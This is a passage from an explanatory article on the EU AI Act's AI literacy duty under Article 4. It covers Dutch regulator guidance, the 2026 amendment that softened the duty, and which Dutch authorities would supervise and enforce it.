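- **Measures:** the date of the training afternoon, who came, the faulty translation they corrected and the rule on confidential texts. The owner adds a sentence on why she chose this exercise.
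- **Follow-up:** mistakes since then, what the owner changed because of them and the date of the next session.

The sentence explaining why the exercise was chosen is easy to forget, but it matters because measures must take account of people's knowledge and the context. An attendance list alone does not show that anyone considered either. A larger organisation that follows the AP's plan will already have most of this material in its inventory, goals and management reports.

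Test scores are optional, and an employer that stores them has to comply with the GDPR because they are personal data. Recording who took which training and when is still sensible for a risky system, because a regulator may later ask about a particular employee.

### When something goes wrong

The AP writes that a demonstrable lack of AI literacy may play a role when a regulator assesses an incident under the AI Act, for instance if poor training or guidance caused the incident. Suppose the insurer's agency worker from the earlier example, who uses a tool that flags suspicious claims, rejects 30 claims in a month because she takes every flag as proof of fraud, and 25 of those claims turn out to be honest.

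If the insurer never explained to the claims handler what a flag means, the lack of training probably caused the incident. The insurer also breached Article 4, because it took no measures for someone who uses the system on its behalf. If its records show that she practised on wrongly flagged claims and knew whom to ask, the regulator has to look for another cause, such as having too many claims a day to check them.

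The lack of training also may not have caused the incident. If the tool gave false information about the claims, a well-trained worker might have made the same mistakes. The insurer's failure to train her would still breach Article 4.

The AP can already investigate a case like this under the GDPR, without relying on the AI Act. The GDPR gives it broad powers to act when an organisation uses algorithms to process personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency, as the economic affairs ministry notes in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026). Poor training could plausibly come up in such an investigation, although the AP mentions only the AI Act in its guide. Customers may also go to court. The law firm Ropes & Gray says in *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*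 that private enforcement of the literacy duty was possible even before regulators could act.

### From the Commission's proposal to the new Article 4

In November 2025, a month after the AP's second guide, the Commission proposed to scrap the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, the Commission and the member states would instead have to promote AI literacy among these organisations. An employer that did nothing would then no longer breach Article 4.

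The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. Parliament rejected the change to Article 4 in March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament's own position, summarised in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, kept a duty to take measures and passed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, including a ban on "nudifier" apps and later dates for high-risk systems, so it does not measure support for AI literacy alone.

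Parliament also wanted the Commission and the member states to support AI literacy in society at large. The new Article 4 omits this, and public support covers only the efforts of providers and deployers. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

The two versions compare as follows. The original wording is from Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024).

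| Element | Original wording | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "Providers and deployers of AI systems" | Same |
| What they must do | "take measures to ensure" AI literacy | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Degree of effort | "to their best extent" | No equivalent |
| Level | "a sufficient level" | No duty to "guarantee any specific level" for any individual |
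| Whose AI literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | Same |
| What to consider | People's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context, and those on whom the organisation will use the system | Same |
| Public support | None | The Commission and the member states must support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples |
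| Common objectives | None | The European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations |

The law used to require organisations to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to help people develop their AI literacy, without setting a target level.

Removing "to their best extent" may matter more than it seems, because the phrase protected small organisations but also required rich ones to do more than the bare minimum. A bank could now argue that one short online course a year supports the development of AI literacy. A regulator's best answer is that organisations must still take account of the context and the people affected, which a general course that ignores the bank's own credit-scoring system hardly does.

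Lawyers describe the change differently. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) presents it as a relaxation of a strict obligation and concludes that the law now requires no specific outcome. This makes the original obligation sound stricter than it was, since it was already a duty of effort, as the Dutch Senate document calls it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means" rather than a purely voluntary model, meaning that organisations still have to act but do not have to achieve a particular result.

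### Was it right to soften the duty?

The lawmakers' concern about the burden on smaller enterprises is fair, although they do not specify what data it is based on. Small employers still do not know how many measures they need to take, but they no longer have to worry that one employee's poor understanding puts them in breach.

They also argue, less convincingly, that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible sanctions. Many employers evidently do not see it that way. In answers UWV collected in late 2025, 39% of Dutch employers that used AI said they gave their staff no guidance. The original duty was in force at the time, so its stricter wording had not persuaded these employers either, though that may have had more to do with the absence of a supervisor than with the wording.

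An employee who wants money for training can still point to a legal obligation, which the Commission's original plan would have removed. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the outcome as a pragmatic recalibration. AI Campus, a German learning platform, has an interest in the duty's survival because it offers free courses that it says help organisations comply with Article 4.

### Which of the AP's advice still matches the law

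Most of the AP's practical advice still fits the new wording, because the people covered and the factors to consider are the same. The inventory is still the natural first step, and records are still the obvious way for an organisation to show that it acted.

The AP's statement that organisations must ensure "sufficient" AI literacy is out of date. Its advice to determine an adequate level for each role, and to measure whether people reach it, now goes beyond Article 4. A target for each role used to be a good way to work out what "sufficient" meant, but it is now a management tool. The advice on board attention, a centre of expertise and openness about AI use went beyond the text of Article 4 from the start.

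High-risk systems are an exception because a separate duty on human oversight applies to them from December 2027. The university in the earlier example should therefore keep its target that all six HR employees understand the admissions assessment.

### Who may enforce the duty in the Netherlands

According to Ropes & Gray, the Commission confirmed that regulators would not enforce the literacy requirements until 3 August 2026. Each member state has to appoint its own supervisors, and the Netherlands was late. The AP complained about the delay in its February 2026 report on AI risks. In April the Dutch government published a draft implementing act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, for consultation.

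The draft would make three authorities responsible for Article 4: the AP, the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) and the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB). The minister would later decide which organisations each supervises. The AFM expects to supervise AI literacy at the firms it licenses, according to its assessment of the draft, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (AFM, 2026). DNB would presumably do the same for banks, insurers and pension funds, and the AP would cover everyone else, including schools, municipalities and most companies.

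A mortgage adviser and an estate agent could use the same chatbot but answer to different authorities. The draft requires the authorities to agree on a cooperation protocol and to interpret the Act's terms as uniformly as possible, which will be needed because phrases such as "support the development of AI literacy" are loose. The system would have ten supervisors. In a document from the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), members of the liberal party D66 asked the government about consistency.

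The draft separates AI Act supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could not take a decision under the Act without that member's vote.

Frequent inspections are unlikely. The AFM has licensed about 6,600 firms, most of them financial advisers and intermediaries, but its budget plan for 2025 to 2028 includes only four full-time posts for the AI Act. The staff in these posts must also deal with chatbots, banned practices and credit scoring. The AFM expects to need more staff from 2027. It could not yet estimate the work on AI literacy because the EU was still negotiating the new Article 4. The AP's capacity also came up as a concern in parliament's talks with supervisors on 29 April (Staten-Generaal, 2026).

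The Dutch authorities get their powers under the AI Act only when the implementing act takes effect. In its April letter, the economic affairs ministry admits that this will probably happen later than the AI Act requires. The cabinet accepted the delay because it wanted to design the supervision carefully. After the consultation, the bill has to go to the cabinet, the Council of State for advice, the House and the Senate. The government can submit the bill to the House only once it has secured all the funding.

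The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat planned to bring the bill before the cabinet around the summer of 2026. In June the bill was still a draft, and the AFM wrote that it could not supervise the literacy rules until it was formally appointed. The act was unlikely to be in force by the end of 2026 because so many steps remained. The bill's progress since the summer is unclear. Organisations have to comply in the meantime, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state.

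### Orders and fines

Under the draft, all three authorities could order an organisation to comply with Article 4 through a *last onder bestuursdwang*. If the organisation does not comply, this order allows the authority to put things right itself at the organisation's expense. The AP seems unlikely to train an organisation's staff itself, but under general Dutch administrative law, an authority with this power may instead set a penalty payment that falls due if the organisation fails to comply in time.

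The new wording limits what the AP can require in such an order. The AP could require the insurer to train its claims desk to use the fraud tool, but it could hardly make every employee pass an exam, because Article 4 no longer requires anyone to have a particular level of AI literacy.

The Dutch draft sets no fine for breaching the literacy duty in Article 4 itself. The AI Act's list of fines, in Article 99, did not include that duty when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Member states may set penalties for other breaches. The draft does so for more than ten articles outside that list, which suggests that the government left Article 4 out on purpose.

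Under the draft, an organisation could still be fined for ignoring certain formal measures by an authority, or for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An employer that invents training records for the AP would therefore risk a fine, while one that admits it has no records would at first risk only an order.

The rules are stricter for some large technology companies. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For these providers, the amended Act allows fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those "not listed in Article 99(4)". Read literally, this covers AI literacy, so OpenAI could be fined for neglecting its own staff's AI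 literacy. Under the draft, a Dutch hospital whose doctors use ChatGPT could not be fined for the same failing. The maximum fine for a large company under the amended Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AFM also objects that the draft has no rules on publishing warnings, measures and sanctions, so the AFM could not make them public. Other firms would then learn little from its decisions. This would matter especially for Article 4, because a few published cases would show employers what falls short of its requirements.

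### The AP's next steps

In October 2025, the AP promised a targeted survey of Dutch organisations in 2026 to monitor their progress, and a second seminar where they could exchange knowledge. It added that it was contributing to policy, good practices and guidelines on AI literacy, which were still in development. It is unclear whether the survey and seminar have taken place, or whether the AP has revised its guides since the law changed.

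The new recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states have seats, could affect any revision. The Board addresses them to the Commission and the member states, so they would not bind employers. But a supervisor judging whether an organisation has done enough may well use the Board's common objectives as a guide.
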